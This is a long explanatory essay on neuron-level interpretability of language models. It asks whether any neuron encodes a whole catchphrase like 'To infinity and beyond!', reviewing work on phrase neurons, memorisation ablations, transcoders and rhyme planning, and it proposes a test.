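Only the first label describes communities dedicated to a fixed phrase, and Shilov and colleagues don't report how many communities received it. The full class contains about 2,200 communities, so the number dedicated to fixed phrases could be large or quite small. Shilov and colleagues also warn that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad. The classifier used up to 100 prompts on which a community had passed. That is enough to establish that the prompts all involve "each other", but it might not show that the community also works on "one another".

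The whole collection is in a public online explorer, which is the natural place to look for fixed quotations. The phrases named in the paper, including "each other" and "made up", are all everyday expressions.

### Why a catchphrase could escape the search

Llama might have a group of neurons for Buzz's line that this method can't find, mainly because the line is so rare. The method can link two neurons only if they appear on the list together for at least five prompts, and each prompt covers only one position in a text. If the line occurs once in every 10 million tokens, 10 million prompts should include the position just before " beyond" about once. The line may be even rarer in educational web pages, encyclopedia articles and mathematics. The search could still link the line's neurons if they also help with more frequent phrases, but their community would then look like one for those phrases.

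Shared neurons cause a second problem, because the algorithm assigns every neuron to a single group for each value of γ. A neuron that helps with both Buzz's line and the phrase "above and beyond" can't belong to a group for each. Pooling the results from six values of γ allows some overlap, but Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that the method can still separate neurons that work together.

The restriction to the last position also matters more for a long phrase than for "each other". The method could in principle find one group that promotes " infinity" after "To" and another that promotes " beyond" after " and". But it can't connect the two groups as parts of one line, or find neurons at " infinity" that pass information forward to " and". A group could include a neuron that stays active throughout the line, but the tests wouldn't show that the neuron does so.

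Shilov and colleagues included about 46,000 prompts aimed at memorised passages from famous public-domain texts, along with comparison prompts from the same passages. They used these only to build the network of neurons, and the held-out evaluation contained no such prompts, so the results don't show whether any community helps with memorised text. The selection also favoured passages much longer than a catchphrase. For the memorised examples, the model had to be more than 90% sure of the next token with the full context but fail when given only 12 tokens, whereas anyone who knows Buzz's line can predict " beyond" from three words.

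## The "do it yourself" neuron and the dispute over what one neuron means

Many of the neurons in the earlier cases respond to several phrases, which may or may not have anything in common. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in the essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" that a neuron's triggers usually have something in common. The essay, quoted at length by Zvi Mowshowitz on the blog thezvi, gives the example of a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself".

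The "do it yourself" neuron is one of the closest published examples of a single neuron representing a phrase of several tokens, but researchers disagree about whether a neuron like this has one meaning or three.

### How a neuron could grow from "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata calls the pattern recursive generalization. A neuron starts with one trigger and gains related ones, each of which can lead to more. "Diy" contains the letters "iy" and means the same as "do it yourself", so it connects "iy" to "do it yourself" even though those two have nothing obvious in common.

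Superposition would also give a neuron several triggers, but they would be unrelated. Under recursive generalization, features share a neuron because the network treats them as similar. Cammarata helped propose both explanations, and now thinks he and most of the field favored the wrong one.

The usual way of training a network suggests how a neuron could gain a trigger. Suppose the residual stream at " yourself" is h, and the model's loss L would fall if the neuron were more active there. For a simple neuron, one training step changes the input weights w by

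Δw = −η × (∂L/∂a) × σ′ × h

Here η sets the size of the step, ∂L/∂a is the rate at which the loss changes with the activation, and σ′ is the slope of σ. Since ∂L/∂a is negative here, the step adds a little of h to w, and the neuron responds more strongly to "do it yourself" next time. Training strengthens the response to a phrase if the neuron's output would lower the loss there, however the phrase is spelled. A neuron that promotes " kit" and " project" after "diy" would be useful after "do it yourself" as well.

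The slope σ′ is close to zero when a neuron is far from active, so training mostly strengthens weak responses the neuron already has. This fits the idea of growth by small steps. But a neuron could gain an unrelated trigger in the same way if its output happened to be useful there, so we can't tell from the training rule which explanation is right.

The passage about this neuron gives its triggers in order, but not the strength of its response to each. Confirming the order would require checkpoints from training, like the ones Quirke and colleagues used to find when the German neuron in Pythia formed, because no one could tell from the finished neuron alone whether "iy" or "do it yourself" came first.

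Cammarata says that the neuron "detects" the phrase, which suggests recognition rather than completion.

### One meaning or a chain of meanings

Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. The neuron responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. A 2020 paper that Cammarata co-wrote presented it as a mixture of unrelated concepts, but he now thinks the images share a V shape. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (2026), the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. Cammarata revised the essay on October 30 to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

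The V shape is a better explanation than "cats or cars" because it predicts responses to new images, such as the pool table, that a list of cats and cars would not.

Cammarata also describes a neuron in a large language model that responded to "pr", some Bengali text and web addresses containing Base64, a code that represents data as letters and digits. These seemed unrelated until he decoded the addresses and found words with "pr". Translating the Bengali also suggested a link to "pr". A neuron can therefore look polysemantic because the observer can't read the text that activates it.

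The LessWrong post *polysemanticity is a misnomer* makes a similar argument with the word "gate". If a culture had separate words for gates for people and gates for vehicles, its members might think the English word had two meanings, while English speakers see one concept with several uses.

The "do it yourself" neuron is a harder case for this view. All gates have something in common, and so do all images with a V shape, but "iy" and "do it yourself" are related only through "diy". If a chain of associations counts as one meaning, it is easy to find such a chain after the fact. Neuron 111 in the smallest Pythia model responds to "prime factors" and to German words beginning with "Schönhe". A determined observer could connect them by noting that mathematicians admire the beauty of prime numbers and that "Schönheit" is German for beauty. Researchers could test how much of this is hindsight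 by giving people triggers from different neurons and seeing how often they still find a connection.

### What the audits counted

Cammarata supports the argument with preliminary audits of two language models. The Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) gives the figures for GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model with the " an" neuron. Mowshowitz quotes the figures for Qwen3-32B, a newer Alibaba model.

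| Audit | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | all 307,200 neurons | 1.7% interpretable |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | 500 randomly chosen neurons | about 70% have one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | neuron poles | about 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood |

A neuron pole is one of the two ends of a neuron's range, positive or negative. Poles matter in models with gated MLP blocks, where a neuron multiplies two numbers, here based on g and u:

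a = σ(g) × u

When g is large and positive, σ(g) is close to g. The activation is then roughly

g × u = ¼[(g + u)² − (g − u)²]

A strongly positive activation requires a large g + u, while a strongly negative one requires a large g − u. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, report that these two combinations correspond to nearly orthogonal directions in the residual stream. Positive and negative activations can therefore have unrelated triggers, and their effects are opposite. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend treating them as separate features.

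Judging each pole separately makes sense, but it also makes a neuron look simpler than it is. A neuron that responds positively to film quotations and negatively to tax forms has one main job at each pole, but the two jobs are unrelated. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles will have one main job in about 81% of neurons. GPT-2's neurons hardly go below zero, so the distinction matters much less there.

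The two GPT-2 figures aren't directly comparable either, because the 2023 project scored explanations that a language model had written, while the 2026 audit used newer AI tools to test whether each neuron has one main meaning. The "do it yourself" neuron could pass the newer test with "diy" as its main meaning. It might well have failed in 2023, because an explanation that mentioned only the letters "iy" would not predict activity on "do it yourself". Sample size isn't the problem, since a random sample of 500 gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

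Both audits examined the same model, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from changes in the tools and the standard. The audits don't show how much each contributed. Comparing 1.7% with the 90% for Qwen3-32B also involves a different model, and poles instead of neurons. Mowshowitz calls the essay good and important work but rejects that comparison because it isn't like for like.

Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million MLP neurons, or 3.3 million poles, so the 2–4% that nobody yet understands still amounts to roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles. Neurons with rare triggers could easily be among them, because an auditor would have few examples to study.

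### Nanda's objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). Several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. He called the work interesting but said it doesn't significantly change the overall picture of interpretability.

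Cammarata's answer to this, in his essay, is that we should treat a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, since the network probably uses them in similar ways. The neuron's fixed output vector gives this some support. The neuron pushes the residual stream in the same direction whether the trigger is "diy" or "do it yourself", and the model can use the same push in both cases.

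The argument is weaker for "iy", which also appears in "Riyadh" and "Priya". If the neuron also fires on those words, it pushes the model in the same direction there, where a signal about home repairs would not help. Either the output means something more general than home repairs, or other components have to cancel it. Under superposition, a model would have to cancel unwanted output in this way. We would therefore learn more from how later layers use the neuron's output than from what triggers it.

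Nanda also doubts that descriptions of individual neurons can guarantee a complete picture. The Hindustan Times reports his concern that a neuron with a harmless description could contribute to something different in combination with another. Phrases can pose the same problem. Three neurons in Pythia identify "social security" only when their activations are added together, so a description of each one alone could miss the phrase.

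Cammarata expects understanding to build up as it does in a crossword, where each answer limits the possibilities for the others. He also argues that larger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise, and reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. This is a reason to expect progress but doesn't guarantee that nothing is missing, and he presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

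### Strong activations are cleaner than weak ones

Shabalin and Piotrowski provide evidence from outside Goodfire. They measured how easily one can distinguish the texts that activate a neuron from the texts that activate others. When they used only the strongest activations, neurons in Gemma 3 4B did about as well as the features of transcoders, the trained substitutes for MLP blocks that Hanna and Ameisen used to study "an accountant". When they sampled from the full range of activations, neurons did noticeably worse. The neurons' weaker activations formed several groups, each coherent.

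A neuron often has one recognisable function at its highest activations, as Cammarata argues, but it often has others at lower activations, as we would expect if Nanda is right about the loose standard. Whether "do it yourself" counts as part of the main function or as an additional one could depend on how strongly the phrase activates the neuron.

"Neurons as an Interpretable Basis" (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Goodfire, also concentrates on strong activations. Shilov and colleagues, most of whom also work at Goodfire, summarise its results. The paper presents evidence that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B does its computations with small numbers of neurons, and it uses the circuits around a neuron to work out the neuron's role. The resulting short descriptions can predict when the neuron will be strongly active. Checking those predictions is a better test than asking whether the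 triggers seem related, because a wrong description leads to wrong predictions. The paper doesn't settle what the weaker activations mean, and it isn't an independent check of Cammarata's essay, because he is a co-author.

### Learned features as the alternative

Researchers who considered neurons too polysemantic turned to sparse autoencoders, which convert a model's internal state h into a list of features f and then reconstruct it:

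f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

Training makes the reconstruction ĥ as close to h as possible while keeping the number of active features low. Each feature has a direction that it adds to the reconstruction, much as a neuron has an output vector. Transcoders have features of the same kind.

Researchers choose how many features a transcoder has, so they can give it far more room for individual phrases than a model's neurons provide. The MLP block that Shabalin and Piotrowski studied most closely in Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 poles. They trained transcoders with up to a million features for the same block.

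They compared neurons with transcoder features on 1,500 two-word phrases from web text. For each phrase, they used a probe to look for neurons or transcoder features that could separate text with the phrase from text without it. Transcoder features did better, but neurons still had an average AUC of 0.988. The AUC is the probability that a random example with the phrase gets a higher score than a random example without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

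Shabalin and Piotrowski then checked the text that activated each selected neuron or feature most strongly. The transcoder feature fired on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and neurons did so in close to zero. Like the neurons for compound words in Pythia, these neurons separated the examples well but were not dedicated to the phrases.

Neurons matched the phrase more often in Gemma 4 26B A4B, in 20.1% of cases. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many alternative MLP blocks and uses only a few for each token, so it has many more neurons available. Many large current models have this design, and perhaps a dedicated phrase neuron is more likely in them than in the smaller models that most earlier studies used.

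The near-zero result does not necessarily contradict the audit of Qwen3-32B, because the two tests measure different things. The audit checks whether a neuron has one main function of any kind, while the phrase test checks whether a particular phrase is the neuron's strongest trigger. A neuron that responds most strongly to "diy" and a little less to "do it yourself" could pass the audit as a "diy" neuron but fail a phrase test for "do it yourself".

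### Whether the model uses the learned features

A feature that fires on a phrase may come from how the transcoder was trained rather than from the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other transcoder, and nearly half of those also closely matched a single neuron. In one training set-up, many of the other features stayed fairly close to their random starting values.

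They also compared how transcoders and the original MLP block respond to small changes in the input. Almost all the agreement came from features that match neurons, so they are unsure whether the model really represents the phrases that the other features detect. If a transcoder had a feature for "to infinity and beyond", we would want to know whether a second transcoder also found it, and whether changing it affected the model's predictions.

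In later layers, learned features that match a single neuron account for over half of all feature activations. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, such a feature typically fires about a third as often as its neuron. It seems to respond to only some of the things that activate the neuron, which is roughly what someone would want if they thought "iy" and "do it yourself" should be represented separately.

Matching features are much rarer in early layers, where Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest neurons may be more polysemantic. This matters for phrases because Pythia and Llama join tokens into larger units in their early layers. Cammarata could therefore be right about most neurons but wrong about many of those that recognise wording.

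Learned features can also separate concepts that share a neuron. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three polysemantic neurons in layer 22. Transcoder features that combine two to four neurons pick out the colour more cleanly. On texts where such a feature is active, the activations of one of its neurons form a group separate from that neuron's unrelated uses. So at least some of the structure that a transcoder finds is present in the neurons themselves.

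Neurons compare well with learned features for explaining a model's predictions. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. Shilov and colleagues report that on subject–verb agreement, such as choosing between "is" and "are", Arora and colleagues' neuron circuits were about as small as circuits made from learned features and reproduced the model's behaviour about as well. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active poles in an MLP block and added a small trained correction, the model's predictions changed less than with a transcoder, even though the transcoder reproduced the block's output more accurately.

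Each neuron in a small circuit can have more than one meaning. A model might use twenty neurons to choose between "is" and "are" and use the same neurons for unrelated purposes in other sentences. Subject-verb agreement is also one of the most common patterns in English, so the result provides little evidence about rare phrases.

Nanda criticises the essay without defending sparse autoencoders. In the fireside chat *White-box Methods for AI Control*, Joshua Clymer asked whether Nanda's team had given up on them, and Nanda answered, "Basically."

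### Does the neuron represent "do it yourself"?

The answer depends on whether the phrase has to be the neuron's whole meaning or only part of it. The table compares Cammarata's neuron with three simpler ones, assuming that it kept its old triggers as it gained new ones:

| Text | Neuron for the letters "iy" | Neuron for the idea of DIY | Neuron for the exact phrase | Cammarata's neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
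| "Riyadh" | fires | silent | silent | probably fires |
| "diy shelves" | fires | fires | silent | fires |
| "a do it yourself kit" | silent | fires | fires | fires |
| "she built the shelves herself" | silent | fires | silent | unknown |

On Cammarata's view, the neuron represents a few related things, including the phrase. The phrase activates it for a reason, and an explanation that left out "do it yourself" would be incomplete. On a stricter view, a neuron that also fires on "Riyadh" is polysemantic, regardless of how it came to respond to both. Someone who prefers learned features would say that the phrase should have its own feature, separate from the one for the letters, provided the model uses that distinction.

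The stricter view is more useful for identifying a phrase neuron. Cammarata's neuron responds to both "diy" and "do it yourself", so we can't tell from its activity alone which one the model has read. The last row of the table would show whether the neuron responds to the idea or only to certain ways of writing it.

Recursive generalization suggests how a catchphrase could activate a neuron that isn't dedicated to it. Cammarata says that neurons for feelings and social cues are among the most common his team has found. One of them tracks the sense of righteousness when a bargain turns out to work better than the expensive alternative. A neuron for bold declarations before a leap would be no stranger than that, and "To infinity and beyond!" could become one of its triggers. The line might activate the neuron strongly and still be missing from its top examples, because battle cries and launch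 speeches are much more common.

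## Memorised passages and planned rhymes: what carries text across many tokens

A neuron that responds to "do it yourself" does so at one position in a text. Producing Buzz Lightyear's catchphrase takes five rounds of prediction, and something has to connect each round to the next. The preceding words could be enough, because " beyond" is the obvious continuation of "To infinity and". Alternatively, the model could form a plan for the whole line before producing the first token and refer back to it until the line is complete.

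The closest evidence comes from passages that models recite from their training data, and from rhymes, which a writer usually has to think of before reaching the end of the line.

### Deleting one passage from a model's memory

If a single neuron stored a memorised text, ablating that neuron would erase the text and leave everything else intact. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, measured how close ablating small sets of neurons comes to this. They collected passages that GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models could recite almost word for word, including poems, Bible verses and mailing addresses.

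Their most effective method, Hard Concrete, gives every neuron a dial that can turn it down. It then adjusts all the dials together to minimise

(loss on the passage) + λ × (number of neurons still on)

while the model's weights stay fixed. A neuron stays on only if losing it would hurt the passage by more than the penalty λ. Chang and colleagues ablated the highest-scoring neurons in every layer except the lowest, and checked how many of the passage's tokens the model still predicted correctly. The table gives the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points:

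| Model | Neurons ablated | Target passage | Other memorised passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.1% | 34.6 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.5% | 57.1 | 4.8 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.1% | 29.2 | 3.8 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.5% | 57.7 | 14.7 |

Ablating the same number of random neurons caused a drop of at most half a point, so the method does find neurons that matter. But 0.5% of the larger model is about 2,500 neurons, and ablating that many left part of the target passage intact while damaging other passages.

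Removing the neurons for one mailing address also impaired the model's recall of other addresses, and poems, Shakespeare and the Bible overlapped in a similar way. Chang and colleagues found web pages that collect famous quotations from several such works, which may explain why the same neurons affect them. Websites also collect famous film lines, so neurons that help a model recall Buzz's catchphrase might also help it recall "I'll be back".

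Chang and colleagues tested whether Hard Concrete picks the right neurons by making models memorise new sentences while changing the output vectors of only 0.1% of the neurons. When Hard Concrete then picked 0.5% of the neurons, it found over 80% of the changed ones in three of the four models. This makes it more plausible that natural passages share neurons, rather than each having its own that Hard Concrete misses, although ordinary training may store text in a form that the method handles less well.

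A passage's neurons also spanned many layers. In GPT-2 XL, ablating a few neurons in each of 47 layers usually erased more of a passage than ablating the same total number in one layer. Layer 1 was the exception, but ablating neurons there badly damaged other passages too.

These experiments treat a passage as a block, which limits what they can show about single neurons. Some of the 2,500 neurons might help with the whole passage, or each might help with only one or two of its words. Removing all of them together would produce much the same result either way.

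### Starting a recitation and keeping it going

A later paper, *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (Lasy, Knees and Woltran, 2025), examined starting a recitation separately from continuing it. The researchers took 4,047 Wikipedia passages that GPT-Neo 125M, a small model from EleutherAI, could continue perfectly, and shortened each opening until the model's continuation diverged from the passage. In one passage about a Pakistani sportsman, the next words were "field hockey", but the model preferred "politician" after the shortened opening. Given "field", it continued with "hockey".

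One correct word was enough for the model to recover the next, although even a model that had never memorised the passage could reasonably guess " hockey" after "field".

Lasy and colleagues then found 141 connections between the model's components, about 0.4% of the total, that influenced whether it started to recite. The same connections also mattered for continuing. When the researchers replaced the signals on them with signals from text that had diverged from the memorised passage, the model's accuracy on the next memorised token fell from 97% to about 13%. The connections identified by studying continuation had much less effect on whether the model started to recite.

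The 141 connections performed poorly when Lasy and colleagues used zeros or averages instead of signals from matched texts, so the result may depend on how they paired the examples. The result still suggests looking at the opening quotation mark in Buzz's line, where he could say almost anything and a component that determines whether he says his catchphrase should matter most.

In an earlier study of the same model, *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) examined which words in a text trigger a recitation. They used 442 paragraphs for which the model could recite 50 tokens exactly after reading the previous 50. They replaced those first 50 tokens with random ones, one at a time. In one paragraph, replacing "email", about 20 tokens before the recitation began, made the model depart from the original text 45 tokens sooner.

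On average, though, memorised paragraphs were harder to disrupt than other text. The measure also exaggerates some failures because it stops counting at the first wrong token. For example, after one altered opening, the model wrote "03 in your inbox every week" instead of "three actions in your inbox every week", then returned to the original wording.

One attention head in layer 1 was especially involved, and it attends mostly to rare words, such as "Subscribe" and "Washington". Stoehr and colleagues speculate that the model uses a paragraph's rare words as a signature to look up the rest. In a scene from *Toy Story*, "Buzz" and "Star Command" could serve as the signature before the catchphrase begins, and " infinity" could be added once Buzz has said it.

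Stoehr and colleagues also made the model forget passages by retraining only the 0.1% of its weights with the largest gradients. This damaged its continuations of other text less than retraining all the weights did, but they still found it hard to leave those continuations unchanged. They measured the damage on paragraphs the model had not memorised, so the experiment doesn't show whether other memorised passages survived.

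Lasy and colleagues found recitation fairly easy to stop, whereas Stoehr and colleagues found memorised text hard to corrupt. Lasy and colleagues suggest that both findings could be right, because a small, easily disrupted circuit may control when recitation starts while the text itself is spread more widely through the model.

Work by Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) suggests there may be many triggers. According to the summary in *Guess or Recall?* (2025), certain sequences in the opening cause the lower layers to represent influential tokens from later in the passage, and the model's general knowledge of language fills the gaps. So a cue can influence text beyond the next word, even though no single point in the model encodes the whole passage.

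Many of the memorised paragraphs in Stoehr and colleagues' study are standard web text, such as newsletter forms and trademark notices, and the researchers prompted the model with 50 tokens of the paragraph itself. Buzz's whole catchphrase, by contrast, has only five tokens, and people quote it in all sorts of settings, so the cue for its first word, "To", has to come from the scene.

### Reciting a line without a unit for the whole

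A model could produce Buzz's line without any component that represents all of it. If c is the text up to the opening quotation mark, the probability of the line is

p("To" | c) × p(" infinity" | c, "To") × p(" and" | c, "To infinity") × p(" beyond" | c, "To infinity and") × p("!" | c, "To infinity and beyond")

Suppose these five probabilities are 0.10, 0.50, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.90, which are invented numbers. The model then has about a 4% chance of writing the whole line, but once it has written "To infinity", it has an 86% chance of finishing.

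Different neurons can act at each step. The scene makes "To" more likely and still helps with " infinity", but after that the words the model has already written are the main cue for the next one, much as singing one line of a song can bring back the line after it.

The formula applies to every model that writes one token at a time, including one that plans, so it isn't evidence that models rely on cueing. But it does show that a predictable line isn't evidence of a plan. In Hanna and Ameisen's example, a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many future tokens from the model's internal state, even though the task requires no planning.

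### Planning a rhyme

Rhymes make planning easier to detect, because a line has to lead naturally to a word with the right sound. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model could end the line with "a powerful habit" instead, dropping the "like a" comparison. They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases.

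These are learned features, not neurons, and each plan concerns one word. The "green" feature also activates when the word "green" appears elsewhere, so it seems to be an ordinary word feature that can activate early. The experiment's results can be explained without a feature for the whole line.

The experiment partly supports a commenter's suggestion, under the " an" post, to look for neurons that are active two or three steps before a token appears. The commenter expected related words to compete before one of them came out, and "rabbit" and "habit" fit this. But the planning features were active at the line break, not throughout the line. The model can use attention to retrieve the plan from the line break when needed, so no feature has to stay active. If a model planned " beyond" at the opening quotation mark, four tokens ahead, a search of only the previous two or three tokens would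 miss it.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) traced how this looking back works in Gemma 2 9B. They took the model's average state at the end of lines with one rhyme, subtracted its average state at the end of lines with another, and multiplied the difference by 1.5. Adding the result at a single token changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. After a line ending in "a bird's wing", the model normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards rhymes in "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

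In four couplets, Maar and colleagues picked a point in the second line where steering changed the model's most likely next word. Copying the outputs of two attention heads from the steered run reproduced 59–93% of the effect. These heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they affect the output mainly near the end of the second line. Later MLP blocks turn the information from these heads into particular words.

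The heads used for rhyming contributed little when the model answered questions, and a different head seemed important for that task. The model might use still other heads to plan a catchphrase.

### How far ahead models plan

Researchers disagree about how much models plan. Maar and colleagues found evidence of planning in all 23 open models they tested, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen studied rhyming couplets in the Qwen-3 family and found that even the larger models seldom plan far ahead.

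Hanna and Ameisen count an internal representation of a future word as a plan only if it causes the model both to write that word later and to write words that prepare for it. For example, in "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This isn't enough for a plan, because the model would probably write "is" whether or not it knew the capital.

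When Hanna and Ameisen steered the larger Qwen-3 models towards a new rhyme, the rhyme often changed, and so did the words leading up to it. But the new words didn't clearly prepare for the new rhyme, because with steering still on, the models were about as likely to reach it from the original words. In a typical couplet, the models seem to begin the second line with little planning and look back for the rhyme when they near its end.

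The disagreement comes partly from differences between the tests. Maar and colleagues removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. It produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the remaining words must have favoured that rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen left in the first line, whose rhyme could easily outweigh a weak hint in the second.

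*Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested, including Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters, depend on the last word of the first line throughout the second line, even though the line break also contains information that could support planning. These models may therefore be finding the rhyme by responding to a distant cue instead of following a plan they have already made.

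The closest thing to a planned phrase is a feature that promotes a specific word some way ahead, rather than a whole line. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model had such features in a few couplets, such as one for "night" before it wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen activated features like these while models continued simple stories, the larger models sometimes produced a whole phrase that led up to the word, such as "in the night" or "had a recurring dream". In the same way, activating a feature for " beyond" might make a model write "To infinity and" first. But the effect in the stories was sensitive to the strength of the intervention, and few outputs were coherent, contained the word and adapted the text to fit it.

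Both studies found more planning in larger models, and Maar and colleagues also found more after instruction tuning. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage planning, because it supplies the correct earlier words even when the model would have got them wrong. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output doesn't supply those words. Current frontier models may therefore plan phrases more often than the models in these studies.

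### Where cueing and planning differ for Buzz's line

On the planning account, the model has selected the catchphrase by the time it reaches the opening quotation mark. It might represent the whole phrase, or only the last word, " beyond". At each later position, attention carries the plan forward, and the MLP blocks combine it with the words already written to choose the next one.

The two accounts make different predictions if we interfere with the model. Suppose we find a possible signal for Buzz's line at the quotation mark and replace it with a signal for " away", the last word of Superman's "Up, up and away!"

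| Test | Cueing alone | Held plan |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the signal at the quotation mark, but supply "To" | " infinity" is about as likely as before | " infinity" becomes less likely |
| Replace the signal with one for " away" | no reason to begin with "Up" | "Up" becomes more likely |
| Change " infinity" to " eternity" after Buzz has said it | " beyond" becomes less likely | " beyond" remains fairly likely |
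| Supply all of "To infinity and" | " beyond" is very likely | " beyond" is very likely |

The " eternity" test is weaker than it looks because "To eternity and beyond" is already a natural phrase. To account for this, we would need to compare Buzz with a speaker who has no catchphrase. The replacement test is closer to the rhyme experiments because it checks whether changing a later word changes the words that lead up to it.

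The last row can't distinguish between the accounts, because by then the preceding words are such a strong cue that a plan would add little. A search for neurons that predict " beyond" would naturally start there too, so it could find useful neurons without showing whether the model had planned the line.

A model could also combine the two, using a plan to start the line and the preceding words to finish it. This is plausible because, in memorised passages, the connections that start a recitation seem to have more effect than those that only continue it. If so, a neuron for the whole catchphrase would be most useful at the quotation mark and perhaps after "To", and could stop firing before " beyond" without affecting the line.

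## What evidence would establish a catchphrase neuron

A neuron that helps to start Buzz's line could be different from one that helps to finish it, and a search for either could instead find a neuron for " infinity", for Buzz or for film quotations. The test proposed below uses methods from earlier studies to distinguish these possibilities. Nobody has run it, and its example results are invented.

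### How neuron explanations go wrong

Researchers usually try to find out what a neuron represents by collecting the texts that activate it most and looking for a pattern. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed that this can be badly misleading. They studied BERT, a Google model that turns each sentence into 768 numbers, and treated each number as a neuron. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, it responded most to those that began with dates, and among sentences from novels, to those that described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

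Pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets made up of the sentences that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of random sets. But they also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons, so a clear pattern isn't evidence that a neuron is special. This is partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers, so the most extreme sentences in any direction tend to resemble each other.

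Neo and colleagues argue that neurons for a particular next token are less prone to this illusion, because they should promote that token in any kind of text. That argument helps identify a neuron for " an", but a neuron that promotes " beyond" in every kind of text probably represents the word rather than a catchphrase containing it.

Explanations written by language models can also be inaccurate. In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, then scored each explanation by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 explanations that had scored at least 0.8 out of 1. On average, a neuron fired on only 64% of new examples that fitted its explanation, and only half of the strings it fired on fitted the explanation. The paper counted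 any activation above zero as firing, so some of the mismatches may have been weak responses.

The original scores did not reflect these errors because they used only ten passages per neuron, five with strong activations and five chosen at random. Suppose an explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001", but the neuron responds only to 2000. Random passages rarely mention 2001, so the explanation can still get a perfect score. Phrases like "to infinity and back" are also too rare to appear by chance, so a test has to include them deliberately.

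Giving each neuron several explanations only partly solves the problem. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to sort a neuron's top examples into groups and refine an explanation for each. It found about five meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, but the average correlation between predicted and real activations was only about 0.4 to 0.5.

### State the claim first

A vague claim about what a neuron represents is hard to refute. Huang and colleagues point out that over 30% of GPT-4's explanations contain the words "related to". If an explanation says a neuron responds to "phrases related to Buzz's catchphrase", the neuron could also respond to "I'll be back" without contradicting it.

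Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, propose a more exact language for descriptions. It has separate expressions for an exact string, the variants of a word, and a category such as colours, and it can limit any of these to a context. It can therefore distinguish "to infinity and beyond" anywhere from the same string when Buzz is speaking. In tests on learned features, these descriptions were about as accurate as ordinary English and usually shorter. But they cover only the text that activates a feature, so researchers would still need to specify the neuron's job and the position where it acts:

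| Job | Claim | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising | The neuron fires at " beyond" when the previous words are "To infinity and" | It fires just as strongly at the end of "above and beyond" |
| Completing | After "To infinity and", the neuron makes " beyond" more likely | Removing it, even along with its substitutes, leaves " beyond" just as likely |
| Holding | The neuron is active from the opening quotation mark until " beyond", and helps to produce the line | It is just as active during Buzz's other lines |

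Researchers should also decide in advance whether the claim is about the wording or about Buzz's use of it, and how active the neuron must be to count as firing. They could set the threshold at half the neuron's median activation on one batch of catchphrases, then keep it fixed for all later texts.

### The texts

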